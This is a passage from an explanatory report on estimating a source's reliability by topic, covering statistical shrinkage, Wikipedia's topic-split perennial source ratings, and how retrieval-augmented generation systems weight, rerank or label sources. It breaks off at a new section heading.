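A global score is therefore the better predictor for a general newspaper whose accuracy differs little between subjects, unless someone has checked dozens of its statements on the topic. For a sports site that occasionally writes about medicine, a handful of medical checks may be more informative than hundreds of checks on match results. A shrinkage estimate usually predicts better than either the global score or the topic record alone, provided that m is about right. It can still be worse for an unusual source. For example, if a source is far less accurate on a topic than it is overall, the global score will keep the estimate too high until the topic record is fairly long.

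People can test these choices on data they already have by hiding a fifth of the checked statements, calculating each kind of score from the rest, and seeing which score best predicts whether the hidden statements are correct. The same test can help choose m.

### Choosing the topics

Disputes over a topic's boundaries are partly about values, but the boundaries also affect how well the scores predict. A source's reliability is more likely to be consistent within a narrow topic, but a broad topic has more checked statements from which to estimate it.

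Suppose a source is right on 80% of medical statements. If it is right on 95% of nutrition statements and 65% of drug statements, separate estimates become more accurate than the average after about ten checks on drugs, but if the rates are 82% and 78%, this takes about 400 checks on each. The best way to divide a topic therefore depends on how much data there is. It may also differ between sources, because another outlet may be equally reliable on both subjects.

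Fixed categories, such as the book categories in Azzalini and colleagues' data, are easy to understand and stay the same when new documents arrive, but many items fit more than one. Only 9% of the books belonged to several categories, while 70% of the films had several genres. DART did better than LTM on books and worse on films. That overlap may be related to the difference, although the film data also had far fewer sources.

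Learned clusters don't need a list of categories, but someone usually has to choose the number of clusters. Clusters based only on wording can put questions together even when a source is more reliable on some than on others. For example, a shop that sells supplements may be right about how much vitamin C an orange contains and wrong about whether vitamin C cures colds. FaitCrowd partly avoids this by also using the answers to form its topics, so it can separate similarly worded questions if different sources do well on them, but it needs a lot of overlapping answers.

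Embeddings, which represent each statement as a vector, can avoid boundaries altogether. Deng, Li and colleagues (2019), in *MedTruth*, used them to combine information from 360 doctors and 12,501 users of medical question sites, so that rare facts could borrow evidence from similar ones. Each doctor or user still had only one reliability weight. A source's record could borrow in the same way if each past statement counted in proportion to its similarity to the new question:

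*estimate = (m × g + total similarity of correct statements)/(m + total similarity of all checked statements)*

For example, the source with a global score of 0.90 got 2 of 5 medical statements and 15 of 30 nutrition statements right. If the medical statements have a similarity of 0.8 to a new question about a drug, and the nutrition statements have a similarity of 0.2, the estimate with m = 20 is (18 + 1.6 + 3)/(20 + 4 + 6), or about 0.75. Fixed topics are a special case of this formula, with a similarity of 1 inside the topic and 0 outside it. However, an embedding may give two statements a high similarity because they share a subject, even if one is a measurement and the other is a sales claim.

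### Questions on the border between topics

A question about treating a sports injury could count as sport or medicine. Source A, the sports publisher from the first section, is right on 95% of sports questions and 60% of medical ones. Its log-odds weight is 2.94 if a program classifies the question as sport and 0.41 if the program classifies it as medicine, so a small change in the wording could make A's weight seven times as large.

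Treating the question as half sport and half medicine gives a reliability of 77.5% and a weight of 1.24. This removes the jump, but the weight may still be too high, because whether a treatment works is a medical question even when the patient is a footballer. When domains overlap, STORM uses a source's scores from the domain where that source has the most expertise, measured mainly by how much of the domain it covers. For A, that would probably be sport, so STORM would judge a medical claim by A's strong sports record. A more cautious rule would use the lowest of the relevant scores, but it would undervalue some good sources.

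### Change over time

Both sources and facts change, so a topic score also needs a date. An outlet may close its health desk or hire better editors. Li and colleagues describe methods that track how quickly a source picks up new information as well as how often it is right. Jarnac and colleagues note that some facts, such as who holds an office, are true only for a period, and that excavations can overturn established history. A checker should therefore compare an article about an office-holder with the facts on the day it was published. Otherwise, older articles that were correct at the time will be marked wrong, and an outlet with a long archive will seem less reliable than a new one.

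Scoring five periods separately would raise the number of checks needed from 12.3 million to more than 61 million. Giving older checks less weight requires fewer checks. Suppose someone checks 50 of a source's statements on a topic every year and halves each check's weight with each year that passes. However long the record grows, the score will be only about as precise as one from 150 equally weighted checks, with an error of up to about 6 points for a source with a reliability of 0.80. Halving the weights more slowly would make the score more precise, but the score would take longer to reflect the closure of the outlet's health desk.

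## What do crowd-curated reliability lists record about topics?

Checking hundreds of statements for every source and topic would cost more than most organisations could afford. The volunteer editors of English Wikipedia have produced a cheaper substitute, the perennial sources list (*Reliable sources/Perennial sources*). This public table gives community ratings for often-discussed sources, based on years of argument about which sources an encyclopedia should cite. Editors set it up in 2018, and it now has about 500 rows. Some sources have several rows, with a different rating for each topic.

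### From a discussion to a rating

A rating usually starts on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard, a public forum where any editor can question a source. For a serious dispute, editors can hold a request for comment, a formal debate that ends with a written verdict. They held one in 2024 on the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and hate groups. The editor who opened the debate on *Reliable sources/Noticeboard* offered four options: generally reliable, additional considerations, generally unreliable, and deprecate. That editor asked about several topics separately because the answers might differ. Others chose an option and argued for it, and then a few editors evaluated the arguments and wrote the verdict. About 120 editors took part. The Wikipedian's *Did Wikipedia "ban" the Anti-Defamation League?*, an article in a newsletter about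 Wikipedia, reports more than 650 comments and nearly 67,000 words.

A source qualifies for a rating in Wikipedia's perennial sources table after one uninterrupted request for comment or two significant discussions, and a noticeboard discussion can count as significant with only two participants. In the talk page archive *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/Archive 11*, editors complain that some entries come from a handful of people or from discussions five or ten years old. The table marks an entry as stale after four calendar years without a noticeboard discussion, but editors should normally assume that the old rating still applies.

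| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Reliable in most cases on subjects within its areas of expertise |
| No consensus | Editors could not agree, or agreed that the source is reliable only in certain circumstances |
| Generally unreliable | Questionable in most cases; editors should normally avoid it, and never use it for information about a living person |
| Deprecated | Generally unreliable, and editors may cite it only in rare cases, such as for uncontroversial facts about itself |
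| Blacklisted | Wikipedia's software blocks links to it because of persistent abuse, usually spam |

The definition of the top rating takes topic into account. The list gives the example of a well-established news organisation, which is normally reliable for politics but not for philosophy. So even a source with a single good rating isn't rated as reliable on every topic. But the entry for a general newspaper usually doesn't list the topics outside its expertise, so readers have to work them out.

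Editors base these ratings on a source's reputation for checking facts and correcting errors, and on mistakes that someone happened to notice, rather than on a measured error rate. Sometimes they have no mistakes to cite. In May 2025 Vox Media sold the games website Polygon to Valnet, which promptly laid off most of the staff. Editors soon moved Polygon's new articles from "generally reliable" to "no consensus", although they noted that nobody yet knew how the sale would affect its reliability.

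### Rules about the claim

Under English Wikipedia's sourcing guideline, "the very same source may be reliable for one fact and not for another." A publisher's website, for example, is probably right about who wrote a book but is no authority on its quality. The guideline also warns editors about facts a source mentions in passing, away from its main subject.

Wikipedia has a stricter rule for medical claims. Editors should rely on recent work that reviews the existing research, such as meta-analyses and textbooks, and avoid single studies where they can. Editors have to consult a separate medical guideline before they use Scientific American's medical coverage, even though the perennial sources list rates the magazine as generally reliable for popular science.

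Wikipedia's medical rule sets a higher standard for all medical claims, whatever their source. The rule is separate from the source ratings, so a developer who copied only the ratings into an AI system would leave out one of Wikipedia's most important topic-specific rules.

### Five sources with several ratings

The table below shows how editors have divided five well-known sources. The ratings date from 2024 for Fox News and from 2025 for the others.

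| Source | Topic, period or section | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News | Politics and science | Generally unreliable |
| Fox News | Other news | Generally reliable |
| ADL | Israeli–Palestinian conflict, including related antisemitism | Generally unreliable |
| ADL | Antisemitism unconnected with Israel or Zionism | No consensus |
| ADL | Other topics, including US extremism | Generally reliable |
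| New York Post | Entertainment | No consensus |
| New York Post | Other topics | Generally unreliable |
| Rolling Stone | Culture | Generally reliable |
| Rolling Stone | Politics and society since 2011 | Generally unreliable |
| Rolling Stone | Culture Council, a section of self-published articles | Generally unreliable |
| CNET | Before October 2020 | Generally reliable |
| CNET | October 2020 to October 2022 | No consensus |
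| CNET | Since November 2022 | Generally unreliable |

A source's rating on a given topic can change over time, as Fox News's did. In 2010 Wikipedia editors judged it politically biased but generally reliable. In July 2020 they withdrew that rating for politics and science. They objected that it had downplayed the COVID-19 pandemic and reported on supposed "no-go zones" for non-Muslims in British cities, and they cited allegations that it had spread misinformation about climate change. In 2022 editors found its reliability on these subjects unclear (Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard, *Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 385*), and by June 2024 they rated it generally unreliable on them. A program that used a 2022 copy of the table would have the wrong rating today.

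The topics are also defined broadly. A Fox News report on a new telescope falls under the lower rating for science, although the examples that persuaded editors in 2020 did not involve astronomy. The broad category saves editors from debating each science separately, but it may well undervalue some of the outlet's coverage.

Until June 2024 the ADL had one entry, which rated it generally reliable. The summary mentioned that some editors thought it was biased on Israel and Palestine and wanted others to use it with caution. After the 2024 debate, editors gave it a separate rating for that topic. They found significant evidence that the ADL acted as a pro-Israel advocacy group and had repeatedly published false or misleading statements about the conflict without retracting them. The ADL rejected the decision. Editors still considered it reliable on hate groups and extremism in the United States.

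In the same debate, editors considered statements that fall under two topics. If the ADL describes pro-Palestinian activists as antisemitic, the statement is about both antisemitism and the conflict. Editors applied the lower rating to such statements, which is the cautious rule for borderline questions described in the previous section. They also distinguished between types of claim, accepting the ADL's hate symbol database as a source for a symbol's existence and simple facts about it, but not for more complex details such as its history.

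Wikipedia's perennial sources list rates Rolling Stone by topic, date and section. According to the list, the site's editors previously trusted the magazine's political reporting from before 2011. That year is an estimate, because they thought the magazine's standards had declined gradually. Articles from 2010 and 2012 may therefore get different ratings even if the magazine prepared them in much the same way.

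CNET, a technology website, has three ratings on Wikipedia's perennial sources list because of changes in how it was run. Red Ventures, a marketing company, bought it in October 2020, and executives pressed staff to write more favourably about advertisers. In November 2022 CNET began using an AI tool, which wrote more than 70 articles on personal finance. CNET later corrected over half of them. The list also records that Ziff Davis bought the site in August 2024, so the reasons for the low rating may no longer apply. Ratings can also rise, as with the Washington Free Beacon, a US political website that editors consider generally unreliable for 2012 to 2018 and generally reliable since 2019, under a different editor.

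Some entries distinguish between individual authors. The German magazine Der Spiegel is rated generally reliable, except for articles by Claas Relotius, which were fabrications. The group blog Boing Boing has no consensus rating, but editors trust one of its writers, Cory Doctorow, on copyright law. The entry's label doesn't reflect this judgement about a specific author and topic.

### How often the table divides a source by topic

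At least nine sources have separate rows for separate topics: Fox News, the ADL, the New York Post, Rolling Stone, HuffPost, the Daily Telegraph, the Turkish news agency Anadolu, the Hezbollah television station Al-Manar, and Sixth Tone, a government-controlled magazine in Shanghai. They account for about 20 rows. The whole table had 497 rows in September 2025, according to the Wikipedia page *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/Index*, a proposal for reorganising the table. So only about 4% of the rows belong to sources known to have ratings that differ by topic.

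Topic conditions are much more common in the written summaries. The first part of Wikipedia's perennial sources list has 46 rows, from 112 Ukraine to Axios. Seven cover the ADL, Anadolu and Al-Manar. At least nine others have a single rating with a topic condition in the summary. The insurance broker Aon, for instance, is generally reliable for articles about the weather. Arab News is usable on subjects unrelated to the Saudi government, to which it has close links.

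The separate ratings mostly reflect political interests. Eight of the nine sources are rated lower on politics or on a politically contested subject, as the Daily Telegraph is on transgender issues. The ninth, the New York Post, is rated slightly higher on entertainment than on everything else. Limits of expertise appear mainly in the summaries, where editors describe Ars Technica as reliable on science and technology, SCOTUSblog on law and Burke's Peerage on genealogy. Such entries rarely cover the source's reliability on other subjects. The entry for TheWrap is an exception, since editors consider it good for entertainment news but have reached no consensus on its other articles.

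This makes the table better evidence about conflicts of interest than about the kind of gap between sport and medicine in the first section's example. Editors have reason to debate whether a state news agency is honest about its own government, but little reason to debate whether a football website is right about diabetes, because nobody would cite it for that. A retrieval system could still use the football website to answer a question about diabetes unless someone designs it not to.

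Specialising in a subject doesn't guarantee a good rating. The Center for Studies on New Religions publishes mainly on new religious movements, and editors consider it unreliable on that subject because of its conflicts of interest.

### Subject groups and other rating services

Wikipedia editors who work on the same subject often form a group called a WikiProject, and some of these groups keep their own lists of sources. The groups for video games and professional wrestling both list the entertainment website WhatCulture as unreliable. According to Wikipedia's perennial sources list, the COVID-19 group doesn't allow editors to use the statistics website Worldometer for pandemic figures.

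Each rating on these lists comes with a topic, which makes it useful for learning how a source's reliability varies by topic. But each group mainly rates sources its own members might want to cite. The video game group may rate a hundred games websites on games and none of them on medicine. Combining every group's list would still leave most source-topic pairs unrated, including many where a warning would be most useful.

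Wikipedia's new page patrol source guide is much longer and covers sources on various topics, but its purpose is narrower. It helps editors who review new articles judge whether a publication is reliable enough for its coverage to help show that a subject deserves its own article. A good rating in the guide is therefore not quite the same as a good rating for a particular fact.

Other services give less detail about topics in their ratings. Media Bias Fact Check's *Fox News* gives the outlet one factual rating, Low, for everything it publishes, although the website advises readers to check questionable sources article by article. NewsGuard also gives each site a single score out of 100, based on nine criteria that include whether it corrects errors and discloses its ownership. A system that used either service would treat a Fox News report on a film premiere and one on climate policy as equally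 reliable, whereas Wikipedia's editors rate the outlet differently on the two subjects.

The single scores are easy to apply, and each service can use the same criteria for every site it reviews. Wikipedia's editors don't have to use the same criteria each time, so a difference between two entries may partly reflect who took part in the discussion. More topic detail is useful only if the extra distinctions are accurate, and nobody can tell that from the ratings alone.

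### Evidence from what editors keep and delete

Editors also show what they think of a source by keeping or removing citations to it. *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (Baigutanova et al., 2023) found that citations to a source lasted under a third as long after it was deprecated or blacklisted. The ratings probably caused some of this drop, because Wikipedia's software warns editors about many deprecated sources and blocks links to blacklisted ones. Some of it might have happened anyway, since editors tend to debate a source when they are already unhappy with it.

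D'Ignazi and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia*, trained a model to predict a website's reliability from editing behaviour in many languages. Its inputs describe how editors use the website across articles, and one of the most useful was how long citations to the website remain in articles. The model reached an F1 of about 0.80 in English, averaged over the reliable and unreliable categories, and about 0.65 in languages with a moderate amount of data.

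This approach could estimate the reliability of websites that editors have never formally rated. In principle, researchers could also calculate survival separately for medical and sports articles. But survival isn't independent evidence that a rating is right. If editors delete citations because a source has a bad rating, short survival will predict the rating well even when the rating is wrong.

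Sourcing also varies between language editions. Persian Wikipedia relies heavily on Iranian state media, for example, while English Wikipedia's editors have deprecated Iran's Press TV. A source's long survival in a Persian article may therefore reflect different standards or a shortage of alternatives.

### What a simple label leaves out

Each row of Wikipedia's perennial sources list has a short status code and a written summary, and *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/Instructions* describes how editors build the rows. Most of the conditions on a rating are in the summary, which, according to the list, gives more specific guidance than the status icon. The easiest way to give these ratings to a language model is to convert each row's status code into a trust label such as HIGH, MEDIUM or LOW, but this leaves out most of the conditions.

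The "no consensus" rating loses the most information about topics when it is reduced to a status code. Editors agree that The Straits Times, Singapore's largest newspaper, is generally reliable when the Singapore government isn't involved in its coverage, but it has the same code as The Daily Beast, whose general reliability they dispute. If a program treated that code as a reliability of 50% on yes/no questions, the odds formula would give both sources a weight of zero. The program would then ignore The Straits Times on every subject, including the many on which editors trust it.

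Xinhua, China's state news agency, also has this code, even though the summary records no consensus for "applying any one single label" to it. Editors accept its factual reporting except where the Chinese government may have a reason to use it for propaganda. They also consider it reliable for the government's own views. A single MEDIUM label would leave out both distinctions.

Some conditions would be hard to express as labels. The entry for China Daily, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, allows editors to use it cautiously for facts about non-political events in mainland China. It also warns them not to treat a detail as untrue just because China Daily left it out. An algorithm such as STORM, which counts an omission as evidence against an answer, would need a separate rule for this source.

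A label also omits the reason for a rating. English Wikipedia's editors rate Wikipedia itself as generally unreliable because anyone can edit it and because an encyclopedia shouldn't use its own articles as evidence. They give Statista the same rating partly because it republishes other organisations' statistics and they would prefer to cite the originals, and they give it to The Onion because it publishes satire. All three would get the same LOW label, although only The Onion deliberately publishes things that aren't true. Blacklisting is even less suitable as a measure of accuracy. The travel website The Points Guy is blacklisted, but editors have reached no consensus on whether its news and reviews are reliable.

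People make similar simplifications. After the 2024 decision, several news organisations put the ADL in the same group as the National Enquirer, a deprecated tabloid, although none of the ADL's three ratings is "deprecated", as The Wikipedian points out.

Most sources aren't in the table, and a source can be missing for several reasons. It may be so obviously good or bad that nobody has needed to discuss it, it may cover a narrow subject, or editors may have overlooked it. A program that labels every missing source MEDIUM will undervalue an excellent specialist journal and overvalue a website that invents its articles.

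The table mostly lists sources that editors have argued about, plus some famous ones, such as the BBC, whose reliability nobody seriously disputes. It isn't a representative sample of sources, so its proportion of unreliable sources is a poor guide to the proportion on the web or in a retrieval system's search results, and would be a poor starting point for shrinkage.

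## How can topic-specific reliability be used when a model answers?

A reliability score, whether from an algorithm or from Wikipedia's editors, affects an answer only if some step of a RAG system uses it. The system can use the score to choose which sources to search, to rerank the documents it finds, or to weight the votes when sources disagree. It can also change how much attention the model gives each document, or include the score in the prompt for the model to take into account.

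Choosing, reranking and voting all happen outside the language model, so they work even when the model recognises a poor source and follows it anyway, as many models did in the SMeL Test. Most published systems use one score per source or type of source, but a topic-specific score could replace it at any of these steps.

### RA-RAG and the weighted vote

Hwang and colleagues call their system Reliability-Aware RAG, or RA-RAG, and presented it in 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Ordinary RAG puts every source's documents in one pool, so a website with many closely matching pages can fill the top five places. RA-RAG searches each source separately and gives each source one vote:

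1. Before any user asks a question, run a set of questions through all the sources and estimate each source's weight with the loop described earlier.
2. For a new question, select the κ most reliable sources that have something relevant to it. The number κ is a setting.
3. Have the language model write a separate answer from each selected source's documents.
4. Add up the weights behind each answer and choose the answer with the largest total.

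The selection in step 2 limits computation. With 1,000 sources and κ set to 5, the model writes five answers instead of up to 1,000. This usually reduces accuracy only slightly, because the sources left out would have had the smallest weights.

Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG mainly on simulated sources, whose reliability they could set. It did better than plain voting when the sources differed in reliability. For example, suppose three independent sources answer yes/no questions, and one is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%. A plain majority vote is right 79% of the time. A vote that weights each source by its log-odds of being right always follows the best source, so it is right 90% of the time. If all three sources are right 70% of the time, both methods are right 78% of the time.

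They also applied the method to real sources, including two politicians and one social media account, and concluded that it can estimate real reliability. Three cases are too few to show how accurate such estimates usually are. A single score may also hide differences between topics, since a politician can be accurate about a bill they wrote and careless about their opponents' records.

Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that RA-RAG is weaker on specialised topics. The loop learns by comparing sources' answers, and few sources may have an answer to a specialised question.

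### Replacing the source's weight with a weight for source and topic

Making RA-RAG topic-conditional takes one extra step and one change. The system first classifies the question by topic, then looks up each source's weight for that topic:

*score of an answer = the sum of v(source, topic) over the selected sources that give that answer*

The table applies this with log-odds weights to the medical question from the first section, where source A answers yes and source B answers no.

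| Weights used | A's weight | B's weight | Winner | Implied probability that A is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 2.38 | 1.39 | A | 73% |
| Medicine | 0.41 | 2.20 | B | 14% |
| Sport, because of a classification error | 2.94 | 0.85 | A | 89% |

The question is medical in every row, so 14% is the right figure. Misclassifying the question leads to the same wrong answer as using the global score, but with more confidence.

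The system has to use topic weights at step 2 as well as step 4. If κ is 1 and it selects sources by their global scores, it will choose A and never read B. Medical weights can't change the result of the vote then, because A's answer is the only one in it.

Classification errors can cancel the benefit of topic weights. For example, suppose source A is right on 95% of sport questions and 60% of medical ones, while source B is right on 70% of sport questions and 90% of medical ones. If global scores favour A, the system always follows A. With correct topic weights, it follows B on medical questions instead, which raises its accuracy on them from 60% to 90%. But if it mistakes a sport question for a medical one, it follows B, and its chance of being right falls from 95% to 70%.

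Suppose the classifier mislabels medical and sport questions at the same rate. If half the questions are medical, topic weights do better than global scores as long as the classifier is wrong less than about 55% of the time. If only one question in ten is medical, the limit is about 12%, because mistakes on the many sport questions soon outweigh the gains on the few medical ones. A system that mostly gets questions on one subject therefore needs a fairly accurate classifier for topic weights to help.

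The classifier can also give each topic a probability instead of choosing one. The system then calculates how likely the two sources' answers would be under each topic and averages the results. A's answer gets a probability of 26% if the question has an 80% chance of being medical, and 47% if it has a 50% chance. The system switches from A's answer to B's when that chance reaches about 45%. Averaging avoids the confident mistake in the table's last row, unless the classifier gives the wrong topic a high probability.

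Splitting the data by topic makes RA-RAG's weakness on specialised topics worse, though shrinkage towards the source's global score would help.

### How much weight the best source should get

The formula that turns reliability into a weight also matters. RA-RAG uses N × w − 1, where w is a source's estimated reliability and N is the number of sources. With only A and B, this gives the same answers as the log-odds weights. But suppose source C, which is right on 65% of medical questions, agrees with A. The weights are then 0.80 for A, 0.95 for C and 1.70 for B, so "yes" wins by 1.75 to 1.70. With log-odds weights, "no" wins by 2.20 to 1.02, which is correct if the sources are independent. Correct topic scores can still lead to the wrong answer if the best source gets too little weight relative to the others. Setting N to the number of possible answers, which is two for a yes/no question,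 would fix this example, since "no" would win by 0.8 to 0.5.

*MIRAGE* (2026), a defence against misinformation in long answers, is designed to limit the effect of ratings. It gives a claim log(1 + n) points for having n independent supporters, plus half of a fixed trust score for the website. Trust scores run from 0.20 to 0.90, so the website can change the total by at most 0.35. A second supporter adds 0.41, so two poor websites beat one excellent one unless the order of the search results changes the outcome. This protects against a badly wrong rating, but it would also lose most of the benefit of knowing that B is much better than A on medicine. The protection disappears as support grows, since a third supporter adds only 0.29, which is less than the 0.35 difference a website can make.

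### Choosing and reranking documents

A simple way to choose documents is to set a minimum score. *From Questions to Trust Reports* (2026) describes a system that helps readers assess news articles. One of its settings keeps the top three documents that a language model judges relevant and whose website has a trust score of at least 0.7. Unrated websites get a score of zero, so this setting would discard an excellent specialist journal if it had no rating.

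Reranking is less drastic. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, who published their source-aware reranking in July 2026, chose its fixed figures by judgement for health questions:

| Type of source | Figure |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

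The system finds the 15 documents most similar to the question, multiplies each one's similarity by the weight for its source type, and keeps the top five. A peer-reviewed paper outranks an AI-generated post unless the post is more than 3.2 times as similar to the question, so the ranking depends largely on source type.

The rise from 48% to 72% in suitable documents came from a test with only ten questions. The method was much less effective against ten false documents that the researchers had written to match the questions and planted. The average top five contained 1.6 of them before reranking and 1.4 after. On two questions, reranking put more of them in the top five. Planted documents were harder to keep out when they were labelled as a better type of source.

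Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon then changed the gap between the highest and lowest figures and tested four of the questions again.

| Gap between highest and lowest figure | Relevant documents, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| No reranking | 10 |
| 0.25 | 11 |
| 0.65 (the figures above) | 16 |
| 0.89 | 16 |

The exact figures therefore seem to matter little once the gap is large. But these tests changed only the gaps between the figures and kept the same ranking of source types, which a change of topic can alter. A government website may deserve 0.90 on vaccine doses and much less on whether the government's own vaccination campaign succeeded. To account for topic, this method would need a separate column of figures for each one.

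Learning the figures from feedback raises a similar problem. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon include an optional rule that raises a source type's figure when sources of that type supply relevant documents. With simulated feedback on the ten health questions, the figure for government sources rose from 0.90 to 0.995. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system that gives each source a single running score, which rises and falls with user feedback. If such a system answered questions on many subjects, a high score earned on sport could place a source above better ones on medicine.

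### Spreading trust between documents

Feedback usually covers only a few documents. In *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li and Chen (2026) extend it to the rest with a system called TrustPropRAG. The system links documents that come from the same source, support each other, or contradict each other. It then assigns each document a trust score between 0 and 1 so that, as far as possible, supporting documents have similar scores, the scores of contradictory documents add up to about 1, and documents with feedback score close to what users said.

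The final ranking score is 0.6 times the trust score plus 0.4 times the similarity score. Adding the scores can produce a different order from multiplying them. For example, a trusted but barely relevant document with a trust score of 0.9 and a similarity score of 0.2 gets 0.62, so it ranks above a highly relevant document with scores of 0.3 and 1.0, which gets 0.58. Multiplying would reverse the order, giving the first document 0.18 and the second 0.30.

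Li and Chen tested the system on 300 questions from each of three collections and planted false documents for half of them. With simulated feedback on 30% of the documents, the share of factual documents in the top five rose from 38–57% to 77–96%.

Linking documents from the same source could cause problems if the source's reliability varies by topic. Suppose users have marked a website's football report as reliable, and the site's only medical article has no feedback and no other links. The best fit gives the medical article the same trust score as the football report. The tests could not reveal this problem in the two collections without source information, because the researchers put factual and false documents in separate simulated sources, so every source was either entirely right or entirely wrong. A simple fix would be to link documents only when they share both a source and a topic.

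### Changing the model's attention

As a language model writes, it gives each earlier word in its input an attention weight, which controls how much that word influences the next one. *CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lowers these weights for documents with low credibility scores. A model has many attention heads, each with its own weights, so *CrAM* first uses about 100 examples to find the heads that contribute most to wrong answers, then lowers the weights only in those heads.

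For each question, three small models of the time received four Wikipedia passages and one false article. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, scored each document's credibility. The table shows the share of TriviaQA trivia questions answered correctly.

| Model | No false article | False article, no scores | Scores in the prompt | Low-scoring documents removed | Attention changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
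| Qwen1.5-7B | 55.3% | 25.0% | 29.7% | 49.5% | 52.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 62.5% | 28.0% | 20.5% | 54.4% | 56.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.3% | 36.8% | 49.5% | 57.7% | 62.2% |

Changing attention worked best, but removing the low-scoring documents gave most of the benefit and is much simpler. Removing documents also works with models available only through a company's website or API, where users can't change the attention weights. Writing the scores in the prompt helped the newest of the three models the most and made Llama 2 perform worse.

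Using CrAM with global scores would be risky because it rescales the scores for each question so that the highest becomes 1 and the lowest becomes 0. If A and B were the only sources, their global scores of 91.5% and 80% would become 1 and 0, and B would get no weight from the selected heads, even on medical questions. With medical scores, B would get 1 and A would get 0, but the rescaling would still remove all weight from one of two good sources whenever their scores differed slightly.

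### Writing a label in the prompt

*CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates credibility without any record of the source. It represents each retrieved document as a vector and gives higher scores to documents whose vectors are close to the others. It can put the scores in the prompt, for example as low, medium or high credibility, or use them to change the model's attention.

CrEst's prompt version did better than its attention version in 11 of 12 comparisons, using three small models and four sets of short-answer questions. Differences between the experiments may explain why this seems to contradict the CrAM results. CrEst's prompt version asks the model several times, with scores from different embedding programs, and keeps the most typical answer, which probably helps in itself. Its attention version doesn't select which attention heads to change. Deng and colleagues found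 that changing every head scored up to 14.5 percentage points lower than changing only selected ones.

Adila and colleagues acknowledge that CrEst can give unreliable documents high scores when most of the retrieved documents are unreliable. Two articles that differ only in one figure will also have nearly the same vector, even if one figure is false. CrEst's scores are specific to the question, but they measure how typical a document is, so they can't show that a lone medical journal deserves more trust than four supplement shops.

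A prompt can also describe a source instead of labeling it. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, compared this approach with filtering and reranking. They collected real claims for which a Google search returned both supporting and opposing pages, and took information about the websites from Media Bias/Fact Check. The table shows results on 287 claims where human reviewers confirmed the conflict. It reports F1 averaged over true and false claims instead of accuracy, because 82% of the claims were false and a program could get high accuracy by labeling every claim false.

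| Use of the website information | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
| Remove pages from poor websites | 63.0 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| Add a credibility score to the ranking | 60.5 | 61.7 | 64.1 |
| Describe each website in the prompt | 66.5 | 68.1 | 69.8 |

The description helped all three models a little, while reranking hurt all three. Ge and colleagues suggest that a single score loses much of the information in the description, and that the most credible pages don't always have the best evidence on the claim. Descriptions should work well for topic-specific ratings because they can include the conditions that a label such as MEDIUM leaves out.

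### Which step matters most?

Li and Chen tested the same trust scores at different steps, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model.

| Use of the trust scores | Correct answers | Factual documents in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 54% |
| In the prompt only | 35% | 54% |
| In the ranking only | 41% | 87% |
| In both | 46% | 88% |

When the researchers wrote scores in the prompt without first fitting them to the links and feedback, only 27% of the answers were correct. Including scores in the prompt therefore helps only if they contain real information.

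Reranking helped more here but did harm in the fact-checking study, probably because the two studies scored sources so differently. Li and Chen scored individual documents, had feedback on almost a third of them, and planted false documents that contradicted the true ones. Ge and colleagues scored whole websites, and a website's average is weak evidence about one page on one claim. This suggests that a system should use a score to remove or demote documents only when the score is accurate for the question being asked. If the score is a rough average, a note in the prompt is safer because the model can still read the evidence. Topic-specific scores should be accurate more often than global ones, which would make reranking safer, but none of these experiments compared the two.

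### Has anyone tested topic-conditional weights?

No published system seems to have tested RA-RAG's vote with a separate weight for each source and topic, although several have come close.

*W-RAG* (2026) reweights a company's document collections for every request, based mostly on how well each collection's topics match those of the request. These weights measure relevance rather than reliability, so a supplement shop's website would get a high weight on health questions.

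*Verified Misguidance* (2026) has a table of ratings, from 1 to 5, for how suitable six types of source are in ten subject areas. A panel of 100 experts, ten for each area, independently rated the same combinations, and their ratings agreed closely with the table (a correlation of 0.94). The study uses the table to grade the citations in chatbots' answers, not to improve the answers, but the 60 ratings could replace the fixed figures in source-aware reranking with little extra work. The reranking would still treat all sources of the same type alike, and the ratings are judgements of suitability, not measured error rates.

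*Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) may be the closest to a real test. It deals with conflicts between streams of data about one person, each with its own typical bias. It contrasts RA-RAG's single score per source with learning how the streams relate to the right answer for each question. Because the streams are personal records, the results may not carry over to newspapers and websites.

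*LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback* (2025) uses each language model's scores on different categories of question to decide which model should answer a new question. Systems that combine several models' answers often still use one overall accuracy figure per model, as the weighted vote in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) does.

A direct test would take fairly little work, because RA-RAG's simulated sources need only one change, which is to give each source a different reliability on each topic. Researchers could then compare global weights, topic weights and shrinkage estimates on the same questions. They should also deliberately add classification errors, since the example of sources A and B suggests that an error rate of only 12% can make topic weights useless.

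## Can a model learn topic-specific trust in training?

The methods in the previous section give a model a reliability score when it answers. A model might instead learn from its training data which sources tend to be right on which topics. It would then not need a table of scores, and it could also weigh new documents by source as it learned from them. Experiments with invented sources show that models can learn to trust one source more than another. No published experiment seems to have tested whether training can teach a model that a source is reliable on one topic and unreliable on another.

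### Learning which source to believe

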